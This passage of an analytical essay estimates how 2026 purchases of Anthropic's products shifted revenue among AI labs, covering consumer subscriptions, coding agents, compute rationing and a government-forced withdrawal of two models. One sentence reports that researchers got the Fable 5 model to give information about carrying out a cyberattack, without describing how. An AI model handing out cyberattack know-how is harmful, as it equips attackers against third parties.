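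Claude had also been growing well before the dispute. On 28 January it ranked 124th in Apple's US store. Lee says it rose more than 20 places after 22 February to reach the top spot, so it had probably climbed about 100 places before the Pentagon contract ended. Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026) cites card data from the firm Consumer Edge showing that spending on Claude began to rise sharply around the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI's Push for Consumer Scale and Enterprise Infrastructure* reports that daily sign-ups had tripled since November and paid subscriptions had more than doubled since October. It links the surge partly to Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, a similar tool for other office tasks.

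Anthropic released its Claude 4.6 models in the same weeks. According to Faisal, Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April after that release, but the Pentagon dispute happened in the same period, so the increase can't be attributed to either event alone. Anthropic also made switching easier by adding a feature that imports a user's saved memories from another assistant.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. In June, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and had them choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and features. On average, they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, about a third of the price of a standard plan. Dislike of advertising could therefore have led many people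 to switch even if they had no objection to the Pentagon contracts. Zou didn't ask about military contracts, so the experiment doesn't measure how much users would pay to avoid a company that has them.

Zou also asked people which assistants they trusted. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. However, only 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it placed it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. ChatGPT did better among its own non-users, 54% of whom placed it in their top three. If the dispute had given Claude a strong moral reputation with the general public, its non-users should have rated it higher four months later. But the people most impressed by Anthropic's stand may have already become users by June, which could also explain the gap between Claude's users and non-users.

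On balance, the dispute explains the spike of late February and early March, while better products probably explain most of the growth before and after it. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) supports this with the firm Indagari's weekly card data on 28 million Americans. The number of people paying for Claude rose steadily by about 75% from January to mid-May, with a spike in sign-ups in March. That growth is much slower than the tripling Faisal reports, perhaps because the two panels cover different people and Indagari also counts payments for API tokens.

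### Whether OpenAI lost paying customers

ChatGPT kept gaining users, but more slowly. Its uninstalls rose 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026). Part of the increase came from more people having the app installed. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March, but that it passed a billion monthly users in May.

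OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, and its rate of subscriber losses remained a problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But the report links the missed sales targets to Anthropic's progress in coding and business contracts, and OpenAI had already missed its goal of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the boycott.

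The best evidence on consumer spending comes from Britain. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* summarises a study of bank and card records by Datta, Lambert and Schneider. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Claude's share of spending on AI subscriptions rose from 7% to 29%, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%. Total spending had to grow by 40% over that period for ChatGPT's revenue to stay level. The number of British subscribers was roughly doubling each year, or growing by about 50% in seven months. If spending grew as fast, ChatGPT's revenue rose by around 7%. It would have risen by about 50% if ChatGPT had kept its 74% share of the same total, so OpenAI may have lost a great deal of business to Claude without shrinking.

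Claude's growth in the United States limits how many subscribers OpenAI can have lost to it there. If the share of US consumers paying Anthropic tripled to 0.5% in April, the share rose by about 0.3 percentage points, or around 700,000 people. Even if all of them had cancelled ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost about an eighth of its paying US customers. Many of them surely came from elsewhere or kept both subscriptions, so the real loss must have been smaller, and ordinary growth over those months could have made up for it.

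Some of the people who cancelled would have left soon anyway. According to Faisal, 55% of OpenAI's first-time subscribers were still paying after six months and about 45% after a year, so even after six months, about 3% of the remaining subscribers leave each month. If OpenAI's 50 million paying customers worldwide left at that rate, about 1.6 million would leave in an ordinary month. OpenAI loses only two or three payments from a boycotter who would have cancelled in May anyway.

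Anthropic loses many of its new subscribers too. It has typically kept about half for three months, 40% for six and 30% for a year. If the people who joined in early March behaved like earlier customers, six in ten had stopped paying by September. Anthropic more than replaced them, at least for a while. Indagari's count was still rising in May, and Claude's share in Britain was far higher in July than in December.

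Claude's users generally did not give up ChatGPT either. In Zou's survey, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 34% had used Claude, so at least 58% of Claude's users must also have used ChatGPT.

### Card records from 174 million Americans

Egan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on who pays for AI and for how long. They used credit and debit card records from the payments company Fiserv, covering 174 million people and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. For their main results, they kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be more confident that they were seeing the person's main card. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, reports that this left 82 million people. One of the four researchers, a paid consultant to Fiserv, says the company did not direct the study.

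In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning under $50,000. Consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so a consumer boycott threatens OpenAI's largest source of revenue.

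Between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still with the same provider after a year, and people switched more often around major model releases. Faisal reports that, in the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers.

This can be consistent with PNC Bank's finding, which CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports, that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. On Faisal's retention figures for OpenAI, a new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months on average, even though more than half have left by the end of the year.

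### Why some people pay for two assistants

Michigan Public (2026) reported on Kirby Plessas, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini and expects to add Claude within a year. If she adds it and keeps the other two, her spending on frontier labs rises by the full price of Claude. Whether her case is typical depends on why people buy more than one AI subscription.

Egan and colleagues based their demand model on earlier work by Matthew Gentzkow. Unlike in standard models, people can buy any combination of products. A person's value for a pair of subscriptions is the value of each one alone plus an extra term for having both, which is positive if the products are complements and negative if they are substitutes. The model also accounts for the possibility that people who value one provider highly value the others highly too, because they like AI in general.

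Three invented customers show why this matters. Each subscription costs $20, and each person chooses whatever leaves them with the most value after paying.

| | ChatGPT alone is worth | Claude alone is worth | Extra value of having both | Buys | Would buy without Claude | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes AI in general | $30 | $28 | $0 | Both | ChatGPT | 0 |
| Uses them together | $15 | $28 | $10 | Both | Neither | −1 |
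| Needs only one | $30 | $32 | −$20 | Claude | ChatGPT | 1 |

Someone who likes AI in general and someone who uses Claude and ChatGPT together may both pay $20 a month to each lab, but Claude affects their total spending differently. The AI enthusiast would buy ChatGPT anyway, so Claude adds $20 and leaves OpenAI's revenue unchanged. The person who uses them together finds ChatGPT worth buying only in combination with Claude, so Claude adds $40, including $20 for OpenAI. The fact that many people pay for both therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's growth raises OpenAI's sales, because those people may simply like AI.

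One month of statements can't separate these explanations, so Egan and colleagues followed the same people over time. Roughly, people who dropped Claude would become more likely to drop ChatGPT too if the products were complements, while people who added Claude would tend to drop ChatGPT if the products were substitutes. A general liking for AI shows up as some people paying one provider or another month after month while most never pay any.

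The researchers found that people differ a great deal in how much they like AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. They also found that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so having one makes a second less valuable. Paying for several is still common but has declined as each provider's models have become more capable. Lawyer Jonathan Gropper told Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, that advanced users carry several subscriptions, much as a mechanic owns several screwdrivers. That may describe enthusiasts like Plessas, but paying consumers in general are becoming less likely to hold more than one.

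### What this means for diversion

These findings imply a higher d than a plain logit model does. Because more than 97% of consumers pay no lab, the logit predicts that only about 2% of Claude's departing customers would move to a paid rival. But someone who pays for Claude is already one of the few consumers willing to pay for AI. If they care little which company provides it, they would quite likely pay OpenAI or Google instead.

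Faisal reports the researchers' estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. That is a price elasticity of about 4.6, far above the estimates for API use. The estimate is consistent with customers switching easily between labs, but it doesn't separate people who would pay a rival from those who would go back to a free plan, so it isn't a diversion ratio.

As fewer customers multi-home, d also rises. Suppose 100 ChatGPT subscribers each buy a $20 Claude plan. If 80 keep ChatGPT and 20 cancel it because of the new plan, d is 20%. If only 30 keep it and 70 cancel for that reason, d is 70%, just above the 67% break-even point from the $1 million contract. But Claude's new customers also include people who weren't paying anyone. If 100 of them also buy the plan, and none would otherwise have paid a lab, d for all 200 customers falls from 70% to 35%.

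The market is still young enough for new subscribers to matter. In Britain, about one adult in 20 has a paid AI subscription. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports Sensor Tower's projection that consumers would spend more than $4.2 billion on AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier. Without Claude, new subscribers might have chosen ChatGPT or stayed on a free plan. Cohen and colleagues' app-launch data don't resolve this either.

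Egan and colleagues' data leave out free users and company accounts, and Faisal notes that the data may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores. The February surge was most visible in those stores, so card records could undercount the people who subscribed then. If an employer starts paying for an employee's Claude account and the employee cancels a personal ChatGPT plan, the card data show only that OpenAI lost a customer. About a third of Claude's paying users in Zou's survey had a plan from work or school.

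### Cheap and expensive plans

Counting subscribers can also overstate how much of Anthropic's revenue came from OpenAI. Frommer reports that in Consumer Edge's data for March 2026, the average OpenAI customer spent $22 and the average Anthropic customer spent $63. If an average ChatGPT customer left OpenAI completely and became an average Claude customer, OpenAI would lose $22 a month and Anthropic would gain $63. Even then, d would be 35%, well below the break-even point.

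Someone who moved because of the Pentagon contract may well have replaced one $20 plan with another, in which case d is 1. The average payment is higher because some Claude customers buy plans at $100 or $200 a month or pay for extra use. Frommer thinks Anthropic has succeeded in selling Claude as a tool for making and doing things. In Britain, too, Claude's growth came partly from expensive plans, which were especially popular with people in technical and professional jobs. If such a customer moves from a $20 ChatGPT plan to a $100 Claude plan and would otherwise have kept the $20 plan, OpenAI loses $20 and the market grows by $80. If they would otherwise have bought a $100 plan from OpenAI for the same work, the whole $100 comes from OpenAI.

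## Coding agents: a market one lab opened and others entered

A $100 plan makes most sense for someone who uses a coding agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a whole software task instead of answering questions about it. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. According to *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), the developer types a goal, and Claude Code reads the existing code, plans the steps and carries them out on the developer's computer. The developer can correct it along the way. Claude Code can also work this way on spreadsheets and documents.

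An agent uses far more tokens than a chat because the model has to reread its earlier work at every step. Suppose a chat question and its answer take 1,000 tokens. An agent might start with 20,000 tokens of existing code and add 2,000 each time it opens a file, runs a test or fixes an error. With rereading, that comes to about 1.5 million tokens after 30 steps. Labs charge less for text a model has just read, but the task still costs far more than a chat. On OpenRouter, agents now use about 80% of all tokens, according to *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures' annual report on company AI spending. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

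The software developer Simon Willison pays Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each. In May 2026, he calculated that his past 30 days of coding would have cost about $1,200 at Anthropic's API prices and $980 at OpenAI's. Large companies don't get that discount. Anthropic now charges them $20 per user per month plus API prices for everything the agents do, and OpenAI moved Codex to API prices in April. A company's bill therefore depends on how much work it gives its agents, and can grow many times over without any new hires.

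### How Claude Code grew

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came before Anthropic's AI coding tools, and a startup called Cursor then took much of Copilot's business by adding features faster. In the previous edition of the Menlo report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) note that Cursor let developers use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as Anthropic launched it in June 2024. They credit that model with starting the boom in AI coding. They estimate that company spending on AI coding tools rose from $550 million in 2024 to $4 billion in 2025, and that agents grew from almost none of that spending to a substantial part of it.

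In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, Asplund (2026) estimates that Claude Code's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $1.25 billion at the end of 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026. Cursor's was $2 billion that month, and Codex's had reached $1 billion in January. In early February, O'Laughlin and colleagues found that Claude Code was writing 4% of the code changes published on GitHub.

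Claude Code competes with some of Anthropic's own customers. Willison cites an August 2025 report that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both ran partly on Claude, together brought in $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annual revenue. A company that switched from Cursor to Claude Code had already been paying Anthropic indirectly and may have been paying OpenAI too, but its accounts would show only that it had left Cursor.

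### OpenAI's turn to business customers

On 16 March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were about to refocus the company on coding and business customers. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff that Sam Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were deciding which other projects to cut back. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Quartz). According to CTech, she also told them to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and to win back the lead among developers and businesses. OpenAI declined to comment (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*).

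This is the clearest case of a demonstration effect, a kind of spillover in which rivals learn from one lab's sales where the demand is. The evidence is one newspaper's account of one meeting, and a manager may point to a competitor to get staff to work harder. But OpenAI's later actions match what Simo said. According to Asplund, it closed Sora, a video app that was costing $15 million a day, and moved the chips to coding and business products. By late May, about a third of OpenAI's 703 advertised jobs were in business sales and support, by Willison's count. Codex grew from about one million weekly users in March to four million in April.

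Part of that growth had other causes. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.5, in April, when Claude was slow and rationed. Closing Sora didn't increase OpenAI's total computing power, so a buyer worried about total spending on AI could regard the change as neutral, but one worried about AI that can improve itself would probably prefer those chips to be used for video.

OpenAI was also reacting to customers it had lost or failed to win. The formula for the $1 million contract applies the spillover, g, only to money that is new to the market. If losing a sale also makes OpenAI invest more in coding, even a contract whose money would all have gone to OpenAI has a spillover, and the formula makes that contract look better than it is.

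Other companies entered the market too. xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, before Claude Code earned most of its revenue, so that revenue can't have been xAI's main reason for entering. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences partly so that its engineers would use Microsoft's own coding agent, and Cursor is now developing its own models.

### Whether OpenAI would have built coding agents anyway

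A natural objection is that OpenAI would soon have found this market without Anthropic. It had already tried to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. OpenAI's Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026, two months before Simo's meeting. Willison thinks agents became reliable in November 2025, thanks to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so both labs reached the necessary quality at about the same time. Altman also had a reason to pursue AI coding tools that had little to do with sales, since he called them "probably the most likely path to AGI", meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

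However, Microsoft also had the technology early and, according to O'Laughlin and colleagues, made very little of GitHub Copilot's one-year head start. OpenAI could likewise have kept Codex as one project among many, since it was still funding video, a web browser and a hardware project in early 2026. Codex's rapid growth before the March meeting may have been a response to Claude Code, and Asplund describes OpenAI as a fast follower. Overall, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's success made OpenAI commit to coding agents sooner, probably by months rather than years.

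A few months matter a great deal in a market growing this fast. Suppose that once OpenAI commits, its annualised coding revenue rises by $1 billion every month. If Claude Code's first $1.25 billion of revenue made OpenAI commit one month sooner, OpenAI would earn $1 billion a year more for as long as the market kept growing at that pace. If all of Claude Code's early revenue was new to the market, each dollar of it brought OpenAI 80 cents, so g is 0.8. If OpenAI committed three months sooner, g is 2.4. The argument that OpenAI would have committed soon anyway therefore defends the early customers only if "soon" means within a few weeks, or if Claude Code's sales had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

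### Menlo's figures for 2026

In its latest report, published on 3 November 2026, Menlo estimates that company spending on deploying AI, excluding the cost of training models, rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Spending on AI coding tools reached $34 billion. Spending on the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, and the rest of the coding market nearly tripled to $10 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, names Cursor, Cognition and Factory as the leaders outside the labs.

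The whole coding market was worth about $4 billion in 2025, so the labs' agents can't have taken most of their $24 billion from coding tools that companies were already paying for. The figures don't show whether a rival lab would have received that money in 2026 if Claude Code hadn't existed.

Menlo combined a survey with its own model of the market. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. The $177 billion is an annualised figure based on September spending, so spending over the calendar year will probably be lower. Such estimates also depend heavily on what they include. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares Menlo's $37 billion for 2025, which included $4 billion for training, with the research firm IDC's $307 billion for AI solutions.

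Menlo discloses its stake in Anthropic, which might affect how it estimates market shares. It estimates that Anthropic's share of company spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. For the 2025 shares, Menlo asked companies how they divided their work among models, gave larger companies more weight, and compared the results with published accounts.

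A survey by the venture capital firm a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gave a very different ranking, with OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. a16z polled only 100 executives, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so the two surveys may disagree because they covered different customers. Still, each firm found that the lab it has invested in was ahead. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining share.

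### How Google can lose share and gain revenue

A lab's API revenue is its share multiplied by total API spending. Google's share fell from 21% to 9%, so its revenue fell only if total API spending grew less than about 2.3-fold (21/9). Tully and colleagues put the 2025 total at $12.5 billion. If API spending then grew 5.4-fold, as all deployment spending did, it reached about $67 billion in 2026.

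That growth rate is an assumption, but the result can be checked against Menlo's other figures. Applications made up $77 billion of the $177 billion, so API spending was at most about $100 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received $122.7 billion, including $24 billion for coding agents and, Menlo's figures imply, about $15.5 billion for chatbots. If the labs sold no other applications, the remaining $83 billion was API spending. That is 95% of the API market, so the total was about $88 billion. This estimate may be a little high, because it would leave Anthropic only about $20 billion of annualised revenue from Claude Code and all its subscriptions.

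| API revenue, billions | 2025 | 2026, if the total is $67 billion | 2026, if the total is $88 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.0 | $36.9 | $48.4 |
| OpenAI | $3.4 | $20.8 | $27.3 |
| Google | $2.6 | $6.0 | $7.9 |
| Everyone else | $1.5 | $3.4 | $4.4 |

Google's API revenue more than doubled based on the lower total and tripled based on the higher one. Even the small providers more than doubled their revenue, although their combined share fell from 12% to 5%. Spending on all three labs also grew strongly in a16z's survey while their shares shifted.

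Google may still have lost a lot of business to Anthropic, as ChatGPT may have in Britain. With 21% of the $67 billion total, Google would have earned $14 billion instead of $6 billion. But the total would have been smaller without Claude if Claude's quality persuaded companies to build things they would not otherwise have built.

### What "net new" means

Menlo also reports that 55% of the spending was net new. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) explains that Menlo asked companies which budgets had paid for the increase in their AI spending. They said that 55% of the extra money came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets, and about 23% from labour and other budgets. The 55% therefore describes where buyers found the money and may not measure market expansion. SaaStr says it paid for its own AI agents by not replacing staff who left.

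Menlo asked where the money came from, but d depends on where it would have gone if the chosen product hadn't been available. Money taken from a software or labour budget would also expand the frontier labs' market if no lab would otherwise have received it, so market expansion could be well above 55%. It could also be well below 55%, because some of the net new money might have gone to a rival lab anyway. Suppose a bank creates a new $1 million budget for coding agents, tests Claude Code against Codex and picks Claude Code. All of the money is net new to the bank, but OpenAI would have received it if Claude Code hadn't been available, so d is 1.

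The companies may also have separated new money from existing money more sharply in their answers than they do in practice. In a separate survey, Battery Ventures found that 78% of companies were paying for AI at least partly by moving money from existing technology budgets. Both results can be right, since Battery counted companies and Menlo counted dollars, but they suggest that a typical company doesn't keep new and existing money separate.

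SaaStr reports that the average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned to spend on AI, while the median company spent about 1.2 times. According to Willison, Uber's technology chief blamed Claude Code for most of his company's early overspending. AI spending that a company never planned is more likely to be market expansion than spending it had already put out to bid. Even so, Codex might have caused a similar overrun if Uber had chosen it first.

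### Early purchases and late ones

A company that bought Claude Code in mid-2025 helped prove that businesses would pay heavily for coding agents. A purchase in December 2026 adds almost no evidence because OpenAI already knows this, so the spillover from its demonstration effect is much smaller.

The fraction taken from rivals, d, probably differs too. In mid-2025, Codex had few users, and many early customers would otherwise have stayed with Cursor, often running on Claude, or written their code by hand. By 2026, Codex was a close substitute. Asplund describes developers moving to Claude when it had the best model and back to OpenAI when Claude became slow. Rojas thinks large companies rarely switch, because they build their testing and review around one agent. If so, a company's first choice of agent may determine which lab it pays for years, and the other labs may get none of that spending.

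With r still at 0.6, consider an early $1 million contract for which d is 0.2 and g is 1, which by the earlier arithmetic means that Claude Code's early sales moved OpenAI's commitment forward by about five weeks. This contract would do as much harm as $1.2 million of rival revenue. If d is 0.8 and g is 0.05 for a late contract of the same size, that contract would do as much good as taking $190,000 away from rivals. The effects would differ this much even if the two buyers had the same opinion of Anthropic and bought the same product.

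Still, not every late contract takes revenue from a rival, because some companies add Claude Code and keep their full Codex budget. Axios' *The AI spending flip* reports that several executives at Fortune 500 companies didn't want to choose a single model while the technology was changing so fast.

OpenAI and Google have also done better in a neighbouring market, the platforms on which companies build their own agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a buyer who picks Anthropic in this market is more likely to be turning down a rival that would otherwise have won the contract.

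A company that was late to buy coding agents can still be among the first to buy agents for other work. Menlo puts AI spending at only $1.2 billion for marketing and $0.9 billion for human resources, where checking results is harder than checking whether a program runs. O'Laughlin and colleagues expect agents to spread from software to finance, law and consulting. If a company pays Anthropic millions for the first agent that can reliably run a payroll department, and Anthropic advertises the result, OpenAI learns what kind of agent to build next.

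## Computing capacity: rationed and withdrawn models, and payments to rivals' owners

For part of 2026, Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay, although most of the examples so far assume it could. When all of a lab's chips are in use, a new contract takes capacity from another customer, at least until the lab can rent more.

Anthropic lowers everyone's usage limits and rarely turns anyone away outright, so a big new customer causes thousands of existing users to hit their limits slightly sooner. Someone on a $100 plan who hits the limit and stops work for two hours still pays Anthropic in full, and no rival gains. If they buy a ChatGPT plan to fill the gap, OpenAI gains a subscriber. A company that pays by the token might send its blocked requests to OpenAI, which would then receive part of the company's spending.

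### A contract with a lab that is full

Suppose the careful lab is at full capacity, all its customers pay by the token, and rivals pick up 70% of the use that a new $1 million contract displaces, while the rest goes unserved. The lab earns the same either way, so the contract changes only rivals' revenue, and the buyer's opinion of the lab (r) makes no difference. Leaving out the spillover, the law firm takes $1 million from OpenAI but sends $700,000 back to rivals, so they lose $300,000. The hospital, which would otherwise have bought nothing, adds $700,000 to rivals' revenue. While the lab is at full capacity, a contract lowers harm only if d is above 70%.

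Suppose the waiting customers persuade the lab to rent more chips, which arrive halfway through the year. For the first six months, the hospital's contract adds $350,000 to rivals' revenue. For the next six, it adds $500,000 to the careful lab's revenue, which does as much harm as $300,000 at a rival if r is 0.6. The total harm is equivalent to $650,000 at a rival, compared with $600,000 if the lab had enough capacity all year. The law firm's benefit falls from $400,000 to $350,000.

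If rivals picked up only 30% of the displaced use, the shortage would make both contracts look better than before. The harm from the hospital's contract would be $450,000, and the benefit from the law firm's would be $550,000. The result depends on whether people who hit a limit wait or switch to a rival.

### Limits and outages in spring 2026

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth. According to VentureBeat (2026), Amodei said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, and the company was turning away revenue because it lacked computing capacity. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor's newsletter UncoverAlpha, counts five major outages in March. Some Claude Code users used up a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes.

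OpenAI had more computing capacity than Anthropic. It told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic had 1.4, according to the same newsletter. OpenAI had an interest in making that comparison, but IDC (2026), a research firm, also describes Anthropic's committed capacity as smaller. OpenAI was offering its users more tokens while Anthropic was tightening its limits.

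Nobody seems to have published a count of the customers who left Anthropic because of the limits. VentureBeat names one company, Uber, that was testing OpenAI's Codex as a hedge, but Uber had also spent its whole AI budget, which gave it another reason to consider a cheaper product. Some of the people who took up Codex that spring were probably Claude users who had hit a limit, but it is hard to say how many because others may have come for OpenAI's stronger new model.

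Ramp's adoption figures show that Anthropic was still gaining businesses when it overtook OpenAI in April, so new customers more than replaced any that left because of the limits. But a company that kept Claude and sent its overflow to Codex would count as a customer of both labs, so adoption rates would not reflect the kind of loss that rationing is most likely to cause.

Anthropic then rented more chips. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. The quickest new capacity came in May from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Much of the capacity from other suppliers would not come online until late 2026 or 2027. According to Verdict, the first SpaceX agreement covered more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and a later one added a second site, Colossus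 II. Anthropic said the SpaceX deal let it raise usage limits for Claude Code and the API. Willison infers from this that Anthropic uses the chips to serve customers and not to train models.

A company that signed with Anthropic in March therefore probably crowded out other users for a couple of months, and perhaps again later as demand kept growing. After that, its money helped pay for new capacity. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this sequence. It spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), because customers were filling capacity it had already agreed to pay for. In the third quarter of 2026, the new chips began to add to its costs. Computing and infrastructure costs rose about 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47% (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO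 filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Anthropic is getting some of its new capacity on credit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement for the chip company Broadcom to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt. Anthropic gets the chips first and will depend on later customers or investors to pay for them.

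### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally created a situation similar to the vending-machine experiment when its restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, its strongest widely available model, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, then got the model to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that evening, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports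 that Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

The removal lasted about as long as each of Conlon and Mortimer's snack removals, and neither price nor customer choice caused it. But Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8 and its other older models throughout, so the episode can show where people go when they lose the newest Claude, but not where they would go if they lost Claude altogether. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it.

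Fable 5 did well in those few days. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that it received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8 on Vercel's service, which passes requests from companies' software to many labs' models. The index also estimates spending at list prices. The table combines the labs' shares with the 27% rise in total spending from May to June, setting May's total at 100.

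| | Share in May | Share in June | Spending in May | Spending in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% | 61% | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 16.1% | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Everyone else | 21.7% | 22.9% | 21.7 | 29.1 |

Spending on Anthropic rose by 19% in the month the company lost its best model, but it was 5.1 below the 82.6 it would have reached if Anthropic had kept its 65% share. Spending on OpenAI was 3.5 above the level its May share would have given it. One could conclude that about two-thirds of Anthropic's missing revenue went to OpenAI.

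That conclusion doesn't follow, because Anthropic had won its 65% in May without Fable 5, and for most of June it was offering roughly what it had offered in May. If the customers who lost Fable 5 had all gone to rivals, Anthropic's share would have dropped to about its May level, not below it. Something else must explain the rest of the fall, such as a rival's improvement, a customer's decision not to rely on one lab, or ordinary fluctuation. Anthropic's share in June was about the same as in April.

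OpenAI's share of tokens fell while its share of spending rose, so its customers were buying more expensive tokens. This does suggest that some difficult work moved to OpenAI. A developer about to give Fable 5 a hard task might well have tried OpenAI's best model instead. Vercel doesn't publish records of individual customers that could confirm this.

### Whether open models took the demand

A second set of figures comes from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an essay on yage.ai that uses OpenRouter data to add up the tokens each lab's models handled every week. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5, 20.7% in the week of its launch and withdrawal, and 17.6% in the last full week of June. GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai), went from nothing to 6.7% with its new version, GLM-5.2. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. The essay concludes that GLM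 took Anthropic's business.

Judging by the essay's daily figures, the growth in GLM use probably came from the launch of GLM-5.2 rather than the withdrawal of Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on Friday 12 June. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without it, GLM-5.1 (then the current version) handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Use of the GLM models jumped on Tuesday 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and again on Wednesday, when it released the model openly. If developers had been looking for a replacement for Fable 5, use of GLM should have started growing on Monday. The essay says GLM-5.2 came out one day after the withdrawal, but its own dates put the gap at four days.

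The amounts don't match either. Between the week of 9 June and the last week of June, Anthropic's weekly total fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, while GLM-5.2's rose by about 2.1 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM-5.2, that would explain only about a seventh of GLM-5.2's growth. Anthropic may also have missed out on growth it would otherwise have had, which the totals can't show. In the last week of June, it still handled over a fifth more tokens than in the week before it launched Fable 5.

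GLM-5.2 was also part of an older trend. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February. On Vercel's service, the open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, but their share of spending was under 4%. A buyer who looked only at spending would barely notice the open models, even if they had taken all of Fable 5's work.

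### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's adoption rate among businesses rose 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, while OpenAI's stayed flat, according to Ramp. But *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered that month, largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Anthropic mentions the episode in its prospectus and warns that it could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the article gives no figure for lost sales.

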